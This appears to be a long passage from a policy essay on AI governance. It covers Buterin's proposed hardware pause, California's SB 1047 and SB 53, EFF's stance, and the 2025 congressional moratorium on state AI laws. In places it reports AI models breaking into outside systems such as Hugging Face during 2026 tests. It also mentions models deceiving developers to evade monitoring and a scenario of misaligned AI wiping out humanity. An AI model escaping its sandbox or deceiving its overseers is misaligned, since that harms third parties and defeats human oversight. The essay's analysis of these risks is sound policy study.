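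Liability suits libertarians because it doesn't require officials to predict which designs are dangerous. It works best for harms that are large but survivable. Courts can't collect damages after a catastrophe that kills the claimants, and if an accident would already bankrupt a company, liability gives the company no further reason to prevent a worse one. Compulsory insurance might help, but insurers would then have to judge the risk, which brings back some of the prediction that liability was supposed to avoid.

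For emergencies, Buterin proposed a stronger measure that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would contain a trusted component that let them run only if it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would apply to all devices at once, so nobody could keep a favoured army's or company's chips running while the rest stopped. Until an emergency came, the scheme would place little burden on developers. Consumer computers would be exempt, and the inconvenience of having to go online every week would discourage officials from extending the scheme to them.

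If better software let developers achieve the same result each year with a third of the computing they needed the year before, a tenfold cut in available computing would offset about two years of that progress, and a hundredfold cut about four. Buterin admits that the effect is temporary, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. He wants to use the time to build defences.

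Beff Jezos and bayeslord warned that hierarchies fail when someone corrupts the top, and an accelerationist could object that three bodies able to switch off the world's AI are an obvious target. The bodies might also refuse to signal the pause, or to end it. Because all three must sign to keep AI running, any one of them can cause a shutdown by withholding its signature. A Hayekian would also ask who decides which technologies are defensive. Buterin concedes that the boundary is blurred. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them. This is less of a problem for his approach when private people fund masks and secure phones than when someone is given a veto.

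Andreessen's claim about preventable deaths also applies to a pause. Around 60 million people die each year. Even on the absurdly generous assumption that AI would otherwise have saved all of them, a two-year delay would result in 120 million deaths, or 1.5 per cent of the 8 billion people alive. On that assumption, a pause would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points. People who think the danger is near zero, or that the extra time would achieve nothing, should still oppose a pause. The disagreement is much more about those probabilities than about the value of progress.

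Safety researchers also criticise Buterin's position. Several readers pointed out that smog and the ozone hole gave people years to notice and repair the damage, whereas a superintelligence might allow no second attempt. Buterin addressed part of this objection in July 2025, in a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a misaligned AI wipes out humanity with engineered diseases. He argued that the scenario assumes the attacker's abilities grow rapidly while everyone's defences barely improve. Critics answered that a machine much cleverer than people would avoid the methods of attack people had prepared for. This is a serious objection, but it would also apply to nearly every other safety measure short of not building the machine.

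### Buterin against a race by the good laboratories

Buterin has kept the same position through 2025 and 2026, though his emphasis has changed. In December 2025, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres, Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* reported that Buterin preferred to build the pause button and keep it for later. In a March talk, *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, Buterin (2026) objected to the ambition of automating everything with identical systems in vast data centres. In May, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), published on the website of Andreessen's firm, discussed "sanctuary technology", which protects people without taking away their freedom to act.

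His latest opponent is Scott Alexander, whom he has admired since his teens. In the autumn of 2026 Alexander criticised a strategy he called SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), under which worried employees leave AI companies and warn the public. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause but wants to keep a fallback, Plan C, in which the more careful companies build powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safe. Alexander recommended the same course to Dr. Good in 2015. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI from the safety side, thinks that people who believe they are building something that might kill everyone should normally stop.

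Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, reached a similar view on 28 November through a different argument. He compared Plan C with a bluntly nationalist tweet by an American entrepreneur and concluded that both had the same plan, in which the good side must build the dangerous thing before the bad side does. He described his confidence as medium. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he fears such a race would create distrust even among safety-minded laboratories, and that he would rather widen access to open-weight models, strengthen defences and split up the weights of powerful models. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds cryptographic checks and international oversight.

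Alexander's argument is hard to apply because every laboratory believes it is Dr. Good, and not all of them can be right. Buterin's safeguards need the cooperation of governments and companies that are already racing. If they refuse, a careful laboratory that stops leaves the lead to a less careful one, and Buterin's defences would have to be ready before the less careful laboratory's model.

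## California's frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest AI models guard against kinds of catastrophe that had not yet occurred. Most leading American AI companies have their headquarters in California, so the bill would have applied to much of the industry. The legislature passed it in August, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, and a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. Marc Andreessen and his firm fought SB 1047, and many AI safety researchers campaigned for it. The positions of civil liberties groups, open-source developers and trade unions are harder to classify, and what they wrote to the legislature is better evidence of their views than other people's assumptions.

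### What SB 1047 required

Wiener's bill went through ten amended versions, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices. The most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth as much computing, according to an analysis for a June hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold, except for inflation adjustments. The bill would not have covered a very capable model that cost $90 million to train.

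SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale by an AI acting with little human supervision, if the same act would be a crime when a person did it deliberately or recklessly, and any other harm of comparable gravity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion applied the concept of marginal risk, which is the harm a released model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

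SB 1047 required developers, before training a model, to protect it against theft, make sure they could shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining how they would test for critical harm. They had to publish the protocol, leaving out trade secrets. Before release, they had to run the tests, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, and take "reasonable care" to add safeguards. They could not release a model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and developers would report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. Employees who reported dangers would have legal protection. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to record their biggest customers' identities and payment methods, keep the records for seven years, and be able to cut those customers off.

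Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, under which a court asks what a sensible developer would have done. The bill required courts to consider, among other things, whether a developer's protocol was worse than its rivals'. If a violation led to death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. If a violation caused no such harm or threat, the state could only ask a court to order the developer to comply, according to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*.

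### Why developers of open models objected

The shutdown rule alarmed open-source developers most. Developers can't shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded, so requiring them to be able to stop every copy would have kept them from lawfully publishing a model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the rule "a source of constant consternation for the open-source community" and narrowed it in June. In the final text, a full shutdown covers only training and the copies that the developer controls.

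Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples, can remove a model's safeguards. SB 1047 made the person who fine-tuned a model responsible for the result only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and, after a later amendment, cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the modified model counted as a derivative, and the original developer still had duties towards it.

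SB 1047 kept the original developer responsible for a fine-tuned model until someone else's fine-tuning had used nearly a third as much computing as the threshold for a new model. The committee cited OpenAI's advice to customers that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of words). That is one part in 65 million of the 13 trillion tokens that leaked specifications suggested OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across the whole range between that amount and the bill's limit. A change in tone is much easier to produce than a new ability to design a pathogen, and nobody knew how much fine-tuning would make a safe model dangerous. The committee responded by letting the state adjust the limit later.

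Developers also objected to being held liable for crimes that other people committed with their models. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm. The August amendments partly addressed this objection by requiring developers to take reasonable care, replacing the earlier requirement of "reasonable assurance" of safety. But the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk still covered derivatives. Anyone planning to publish a model's weights would have had to find out what it could do once someone had removed its safeguards, and keep the weights private if the risk was unreasonable.

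The claim that open developers could not comply with SB 1047 was right about the early drafts but mostly wrong about the last one. They could have complied unless their model was dangerous. OpenAI voluntarily ran a very similar test on gpt-oss in 2025. The bill would still have restricted openness, because a closed developer could have kept selling access to an equally dangerous model behind filters. Safety researchers wanted that difference because developers cannot recall weights once they are published.

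### Supporters and opponents

*Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024), a news report from the weeks before the veto, described the coalitions as odd. Elon Musk sided with trade unions and social justice groups, while Andreessen, who was supporting Donald Trump, sided with the Democrats Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li.

The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for measures against catastrophic risk; the youth group Encode Justice; and the economic justice organisation Economic Security California Action. By June their supporters included the state council of the Service Employees International Union, the Latino Community Foundation and many small safety organisations, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA joined later. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told IAPP, in *California awaits fate of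 legislature-approved AI safety bill*, that companies should not "grade their own homework". He had signed a letter supporting the bill that August with Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. In the 1990s Lessig had been a leading critic of Barlow's view of the internet, arguing that the design of software governs people much as law does and that governments can influence that design.

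Andreessen Horowitz argued that SB 1047 would burden start-ups and open-source developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which all work on open AI, raised concerns about its effect on open development. Anthropic had asked for changes, and after the August amendments it told Newsom that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours".

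Much of the organised opposition to SB 1047 had little to do with ideas about the internet. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that included the state's land title insurers, its fuel retailers and the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members supply equipment for road works. This looks like a business lobby's routine response to new liability. The coalition told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix the bill and asked for national rules instead (California Chamber of Commerce, *Floor Alert*, 2024). House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the August amendments but still found substantial problems in the bill's basic design.

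The free-market libertarians were more predictable. R Street, TechFreedom and NetChoice signed a letter asking for a veto (Chamber of Progress, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, 2024). Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by technology companies, made the most direct use of a 1990s idea. Its *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* cites *Reno v. ACLU* for the claim that the Constitution protects programming language as speech, and concludes that SB 1047 would restrain speech before it occurred. *Reno* is weak authority for this because the Supreme Court did not decide in that case whether source code is speech, let alone whether trained parameters are.

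### What EFF asked for

EFF (2024) took the position "support if amended" on SB 1047 in a letter of 26 March 2024, though many people assume it opposed the bill. The committee's June analysis lists both EFF and the local group Oakland Privacy under that position. It does not list the ACLU or FIRE on either side.

EFF's letter was more critical of the bill than its label suggests. EFF wanted legislators to refocus the bill on CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, which would have meant dropping nearly everything the sponsors cared about. EFF thought that focusing on distant catastrophes distracted from harms already happening, and that obscure rules would favour the companies with the most money for lawyers.

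EFF's more specific complaints were about drafting and privacy. The March version counted a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" as a safety incident without defining "sustained sequence" or "unsafe behavior". Developers had to certify that their models were safe and, by EFF's account, faced criminal penalties if they were wrong. EFF also objected to requiring cloud companies to collect customers' details for the government, and feared that officials could order the shutdown of models that people were using lawfully.

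EFF argued that a "safe" model is hard to define, using an example from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A phishing email is an ordinary email that tells the reader to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the AI writing the email never sees it, so the AI could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. The example is convincing for phishing but less so for step-by-step instructions for making a nerve agent, where the text itself is dangerous.

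The Electronic Frontier Foundation had supported Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit over encryption code, but it did not mention the First Amendment in its letter and left the code-as-speech argument to an industry group. Its complaint about vague terms resembles the ACLU coalition's case against the Communications Decency Act. Its support for a public cluster recalls its 1993 call for an "open platform", because in both cases it feared control by a few companies.

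The final text met some of EFF's objections. It dropped the undefined phrases and the requirement to certify safety under penalty of perjury. That requirement would not have made honest mistakes a crime, because perjury means saying something one knows to be false. The final text kept the category of other grave harms "of comparable severity" and still required cloud companies to keep records, though they could now accept a corporate contact in place of a named person. It also kept CalCompute as a plan that depended on future funding.

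### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting in his veto message that it covered models based only on their size and cost. He wrote that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a risky setting, with sensitive data or for important decisions. He feared that it would give the public a false sense of security. But he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

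Newsom's point about small models is a strange reason for a veto, because addressing it would require a broader law that covered start-ups, and he also said he wanted to protect innovation. His preference for regulating how people use AI is more coherent, and close to EFF's.

### SB 53

Newsom asked a group of experts, whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, to advise him. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) took no position on any particular bill and recommended "trust but verify". It drew partly on the histories of tobacco and oil, whose producers knew about harms long before the public did. If companies may hide what they know, requiring them to disclose it is a sensible first step.

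Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, published safety plans, reports of serious incidents, whistleblower protections and CalCompute. It dropped the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, the shutdown rule, the responsibility for modified copies and the duties on cloud companies. In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed further concessions to opponents. Wiener had given up independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and had raised the annual revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

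Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. *California SB 53* (2025) says in its findings that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care", but it does not make this a general duty. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

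The change matters a great deal to developers of open models, because a developer can describe its tests and report the failures it knows about without controlling what strangers do with the weights. Safety researchers got much less than they had wanted. In the definitions that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarised, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can also count. But if a model broke into another company's servers without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer, the developer would probably not have to report it.

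Several participants changed sides, most importantly Newsom. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had criticised the earlier bill, credited the new one's drafters with restraint and respect for technical reality. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had thought SB 1047 beyond repair, was by July 2025 "opposed unless amended", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed SB 53 outright. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., November 2026), argued that how California carried out SB 53 would affect AI policy in the rest of the country and abroad.

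### How open-source developers won an exemption

Open-source developers have since had a clearer success with a different kind of law. California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age at account setup and to pass an age range to apps. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, explains that this suits Apple and Microsoft but not Linux, whose many versions often come from volunteers and may have no central accounts. The Act also seemed to make anyone whose code was included in an operating system responsible for age checks.

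After open-source organisations, developers and users complained, legislators revised the bill to exclude anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado adopted a similar rule. Slater thinks lawmakers too often picture one company that makes a product and controls its distribution. He wants obligations to match what each party knows and controls, rather than a general exemption for open projects. He warns that few open-source projects have the lawyers and engineers to explain this to every legislature.

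Slater's principle is good, but it leads to a different answer for AI. Exempting Linux barely weakens the age law, because most children use commercial operating systems. Exempting open-weight models from an AI law would leave out the releases that nobody can reverse. A developer also has complete control over an open-weight model before publishing it and almost none afterwards, so the principle is a reason to require testing before publication and a reason not to make developers police users. The final version of SB 1047 came fairly close to this, except in its treatment of modified copies.

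### EFF's programme in 2026

EFF has long been sceptical of laws meant to prevent AI catastrophes. A two-page guide for legislators from EFF (2023) rejected the idea that "AI regulation is needed to avoid catastrophe" and held that existing law often covers the harms people worry about. EFF's current programme therefore starts with existing tools, such as privacy lawsuits and transparency measures, and then adds new rules for specific problems. If AI makes privacy violations worse, for example, it favours a comprehensive privacy law.

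EFF's *Smart AI Policy* (2026), published in February, explicitly draws on the encryption wars. EFF says that regulators who thought only about criminals hiding behind encryption did enormous damage to others who needed it, including dissidents, and argues that AI is also a general-purpose technology whose effects depend on who uses it and for what. This is good evidence of influence, because EFF draws the comparison itself and took part in the earlier fight. EFF still supports some regulation. The same post opposes voiding all state AI laws and says AI should never be part of a decision to arrest or deport someone. In June, Guariglia (2026) told Congress on EFF's behalf that governments should not adopt powerful AI without strong safeguards for constitutional rights.

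EFF distrusts the regulators as well. Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, called the Trump administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and possibly unconstitutional.

That summer AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. One victim was Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. In *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) urged legislators to concentrate on the "immediate, demonstrated risks" from these incidents. They argued that better monitoring and stronger sandboxing, which seals a test off from other systems, could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face break-in. They said new law should close the gaps that let companies take "unreasonable risks with the public's security". In November McKinney and Python (2026) added in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity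 Policy Framework* that the developers did not discover most of the incidents until long afterwards because they were not watching their systems closely enough.

This is closer to SB 1047 than EFF's language suggests. The bill would also have forbidden unreasonable risks and required developers to secure their models and report incidents. The main remaining disagreement is over which risks a law may take into account. On 18 September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order on independent oversight and an AI "kill switch". Alajaji, Noble and colleagues (2026), in *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI*, welcomed the order as the start of a needed conversation. But they wrote that the most immediate concerns were not "sci-fi scenarios concerning rogue super-intelligence", and pointed instead to biased automated decisions about jobs. Two years earlier, Chamber of Progress'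 *CA Legislature Passes AI Bill* (2024) had dismissed SB 1047 in similar terms, comparing it to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*.

### Whether to wait for harm

The case for waiting is better than its critics allow. Before the summer of 2026, a legislator who wanted to stop models from escaping their tests had to guess how that might happen. EFF can now cite specific failures and the missing precautions. A rule written after an actual accident is usually clearer and harder to abuse than one written for an imagined accident, and people can support it without believing in superintelligence.

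AI safety researchers reply that some harms give no useful warning. The Assembly committee quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which predicted that waiting for concrete harm "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late". Even if nine in ten serious failures were small enough to learn from, a government that waited for the first one before regulating would run a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal rules, compares AI to nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens, for which officials define the hazard and inspectors check the safeguards before anything goes wrong. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can yet calculate what a new model might do, as physicists could for a reactor.

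The incidents of 2026 have helped both sides. They were survivable, as EFF's approach requires, but they also demonstrated a risk that opponents had called science fiction. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said the issue had gone "from theoretical to urgent in a matter of weeks". Arnold concluded that voluntary reports were not enough and that companies should have to report incidents to someone able to investigate them. EFF's evidence of poor monitoring supports this conclusion, because companies cannot voluntarily report break-ins they do not notice.

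Security practice also leaves open the hardest question, which is whether to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, warns that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about difficult policy choices. Good sandboxing only keeps the model contained during a test, and a law confined to demonstrated harm gives the developer no guidance on release if no one has yet used AI to help make such a weapon.

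Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took a position between the two in their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. EFF's letter on SB 1047 had relied on Kapoor and Narayanan, and Bommasani was a lead writer of the report that prepared the way for SB 53. They accept that AI is transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they think people and organisations will adapt slowly, and that this will determine the pace of AI's effects more than the models' abilities will. They want to reform institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

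Resilience has an advantage over the other two approaches because it helps a hospital keep working through a cyberattack, whoever launched it and whether or not anyone predicted it. Much of Buterin's defensive acceleration rests on the same reasoning, and it has the same weakness. Slow adoption gives hospitals and water companies time to prepare only if the danger comes from AI that people have chosen to adopt, but the models that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 were still in testing.

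## The campaign to stop US states from regulating AI

In 2025, while California's legislators were working on SB 53, Republicans in Congress tried to stop every state from enforcing laws that regulate AI. Overriding state law with federal law is called preemption. Congress usually preempts state rules by replacing them with a national rule, but this proposal contained none. Its supporters argued that the Clinton administration had treated the internet in much the same way, and that America's technology industry had grown large as a result.

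### The internet policy of 1997 and 1998

The Clinton administration published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* on 1 July 1997. Eighteen federal agencies had worked on it under Ira Magaziner, an adviser to the president. Magaziner described it as a commitment by government not to act, according to *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, Rein & Fielding.

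In the Framework, the Clinton White House asked governments to let private firms lead and to keep any necessary rules "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple". It reasoned that technology changes so fast that regulations are often out of date when they take effect. It also worried about the states, whose tax officials had begun to take an interest in online sales and internet access. Clinton told federal departments to follow the principles, as the White House's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997) records.

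On other subjects the administration was willing to act. It wanted new copyright treaties, and rules that would make telephone companies open their networks to online services on fair terms. It promoted encryption with "key recovery", which would let police obtain the keys. The cypherpunks had been fighting this for five years. It also warned that if industry did not protect children's personal data, "government action may be required". Congress passed a children's privacy law the following year.

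The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states for three years from taxing internet access or imposing "multiple or discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce, such as a tax on an online sale that did not apply to the same sale in a shop. The act, reproduced in the Multistate Tax Commission's *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2023), did not otherwise limit the states' taxing powers. States that already taxed internet access could continue, as GAO's *Internet Access Tax Moratorium* explains. Congress renewed the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016.

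### Thierer's learning period

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute has defended this policy for much of his career. He was once president of the Progress and Freedom Foundation, the think tank that published the Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age. He proposed a moratorium on AI rules in 2024, according to the institute's *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*.

Thierer (2025) presented the full argument to Congress that April in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. He preferred that Congress override state AI rules with a national policy but doubted that it could agree on one, so he proposed a "learning period moratorium" as a fallback. It would ban certain new AI rules for a limited time at every level of government, including the federal government, giving small companies and open-source developers room to experiment.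 He credited the 1990s policy with preventing a "Federal Internet Bureau" and fifty state "Computer Control Commissions".

Thierer argued that the matter was urgent because state legislators had introduced more than 900 AI bills in the first three months of 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. But most bills never become law, and the National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that states adopted in 2025. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, offered better support for Thierer's case. Polis had signed a broad AI law in 2024 while complaining about it and asking Congress for a national approach that would limit such laws.

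In testimony to the House, Thierer named two precedents, the Internet Tax Freedom Act and the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004. The phrase "learning period" became familiar through the second, which stopped the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating the safety of passengers on private spacecraft, who had to accept the risk in writing. But the agency could still protect people on the ground, and it could regulate passenger safety after a death or a serious accident. A moratorium on AI rules modelled closely on this law would still allow rules against harm to bystanders, which is AI safety researchers' main worry.

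The influence of the 1990s is unusually easy to trace here, because Thierer cites the Framework, names the 1998 Act and led the organisation behind the Magna Carta. An article in The Washington Times (2024) also cited the tax law as a precedent for overriding California while SB 1047 was awaiting Newsom's decision. *Learning from Internet Tax Freedom* (June 2025), from the industry association CCIA, recommended the same "policy playbook". They all inherited the programme of a Democratic White House and a Republican think tank. Barlow's claim that governments had no authority online plays no part in it, because the plan depends on Congress using its authority over the states.

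### Whether the 1990s are a good precedent

Thierer points out that in 2022 the digital economy added $2.6 trillion of value, about a tenth of American output. That figure shows the size of the industry but not how much smaller it would have been under different laws. Cheap computers and public research money also contributed to the industry's growth, and the Framework acknowledged that government had helped finance the early internet.

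The tax ban is the only part of the policy that economists could test fairly directly, because ten states kept their taxes on internet access while the others could not introduce any. In *Has Internet Access Taxation Affected Internet Use?*, Bruce, Deskins and Fox (2004) compared all the states in 1998, 2000 and 2001 and found no evidence that the taxes affected the share of people online. This is not surprising, since a 6 per cent tax on a $20 monthly subscription is $1.20. The Tax Foundation, which opposes high taxes, reached a similar view just before the last of these taxes ended in 2020.

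Some analysts disagree. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*, the ban probably helped people on lower incomes afford a connection, though with some waste. ITIF's *Misinformation in the Internet Tax Freedom Act Debate* (2014) disputed a claim that broadband use was the same with or without the taxes. Even so, the growth that supporters credit to the 1998 Act is far larger than any effect researchers have found. The case that Section 230 mattered is much stronger, because it removed a legal risk that could have closed a small website. But it did so through a specific federal rule on liability, and the 2025 proposal had nothing comparable.

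The two moratoria also differ in scope. Tech Policy Press' *House Moratorium on State AI Laws Is Overbroad, Unproductive and Likely Unconstitutional* objects that the 1998 law concerned only taxes. A state that goes without a tax for three years loses some revenue and can start collecting the tax afterwards, but it may not be able to undo harm that occurs while it has no safety rule.

Free-market writers answer that premature rules do permanent damage as well. The Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* argues, correctly, that regulation changes the course a technology takes, so nobody learns which benefits they lost, though the effect can't be measured. A contributor to The Hill drew the opposite lesson from the same decade, observing that senators who now regret giving technology companies "room to flourish" were about to do it again.

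The best argument for preemption is that a company trains a large model once and sells it everywhere, so the strictest state effectively sets the rules for the other forty-nine, whose voters had no say. This argument doesn't depend on ideas from the 1990s. It is a good reason for national rules on how companies develop models, but a much weaker reason to stop a state from regulating how employers or doctors use AI on its own residents, since employers and doctors already work under laws that vary by state. Compromise is difficult because safety researchers most want rules on development, and they had little prospect of getting them from Congress in 2025.

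### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans put a moratorium into H.R. 1, President Trump's main tax and spending bill. Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, which supports the idea and credits Thierer, quotes the clause. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The ban covered existing laws as well as new ones, whereas the earlier tax law had let states keep the laws they already had.

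*Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explains that states could still apply general laws, such as a ban on deceptive business practices, if those laws treated AI like any comparable product. Tech Policy Press notes that Thierer had first proposed letting states require transparency, whereas the House text barred them from imposing documentation requirements. The House text might therefore have stopped SB 53, which is mostly about publishing safety plans.

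The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she hadn't known the clause was there and would have voted against the bill because of it.

The Senate's Byrd rule keeps matters unrelated to the budget out of bills that can pass by a simple majority, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the clause to require states to pause their AI laws if they wanted a share of new federal broadband money. He then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for artists' rights over their voices and likenesses. Blackburn withdrew from the deal within about a day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

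The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other Republicans who had been ready to support a moratorium voted for removal once he had lost. A better sign of the idea's unpopularity is that its backers controlled both houses and the presidency but could not find a version that fifty senators would defend.

| Group | Position on the 2025 moratorium | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Free-market libertarians, including R Street and the Reason Foundation | For | Fifty sets of rules would hold back small firms |
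| Andreessen Horowitz and the trade group CCIA | For | A single national market, as for the internet |
| Republican leaders in Congress and the White House | For | Competition with China |
| Anthropic | Against | No federal standard to replace state laws |
| AI safety groups, including Encode and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | Against | States were the only governments acting on severe risks |
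| Civil liberties and privacy groups, including the ACLU, EFF and EPIC | Against | Loss of state protections for privacy and against discrimination |
| Populist conservatives, including Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley | Against | Distrust of large technology companies; states' rights |
| State legislators and attorneys general of both parties | Against | Loss of their own powers |
| Trade unions | Against | Workers' jobs and privacy |

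Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued against the moratorium in the *New York Times*. He wanted a federal law requiring the leading developers to publish how they test for catastrophic risks. *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban* quotes his view that AI could change the world within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". Without a federal plan, he wrote, a moratorium would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy.

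In a letter, 260 state legislators argued that a moratorium would "freeze policy innovation" when "experimentation is vital", according to IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state level powers*. This should have troubled the libertarians, because it is close to the case that Hayek's admirers make for markets, in which many people try different things and copy what works. Thierer answers that a state which regulates a national product makes everyone else take part in its experiment. That is a reasonable objection to state laws on model development, but it doesn't apply to most of what the moratorium would have blocked.

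### Civil liberties groups and free-market libertarians

EFF and Cato had been allies against the Clipper Chip, but the moratorium revived their old disagreement about the power of companies. Free-market groups feared that fifty state legislatures would restrict what companies could build, while civil liberties groups were concerned about people whom companies had watched or misjudged, who often have no remedy except state law.

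The clearest example is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires companies to get consent before they collect face scans or fingerprints. Gundani (2025) describes how Facebook users relied on it to win a $650 million settlement over automatic tagging of their photographs, and how the ACLU used it to sue Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a facial recognition database. The Act applies to biometric data regardless of the technology used, so it might have survived under the exception for general laws, though Clearview's lawyers would certainly have argued otherwise. Congress has never passed a comparable national law, and a group that wins cases under state laws has little reason to give them up without getting a national one in return.

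### Safety researchers and populist conservatives

Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, was an unlikely ally for safety researchers, who had spent years among mostly liberal or libertarian people. He and other right-wing populists blame large technology companies for censoring conservatives and harming children, and expect AI to take their voters' jobs. Many also dislike the transhumanist hopes that came out of groups like the Extropians. Few of them began with research on misaligned AI, but they reached a similar conclusion, that a handful of companies should not decide by themselves what to build.

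The alliance soon went beyond blocking the moratorium. In October 2025 Bannon, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen 2026) describes a backlash against AI that had put Sanders, a socialist senator, and Bannon, a nationalist, on the same side.

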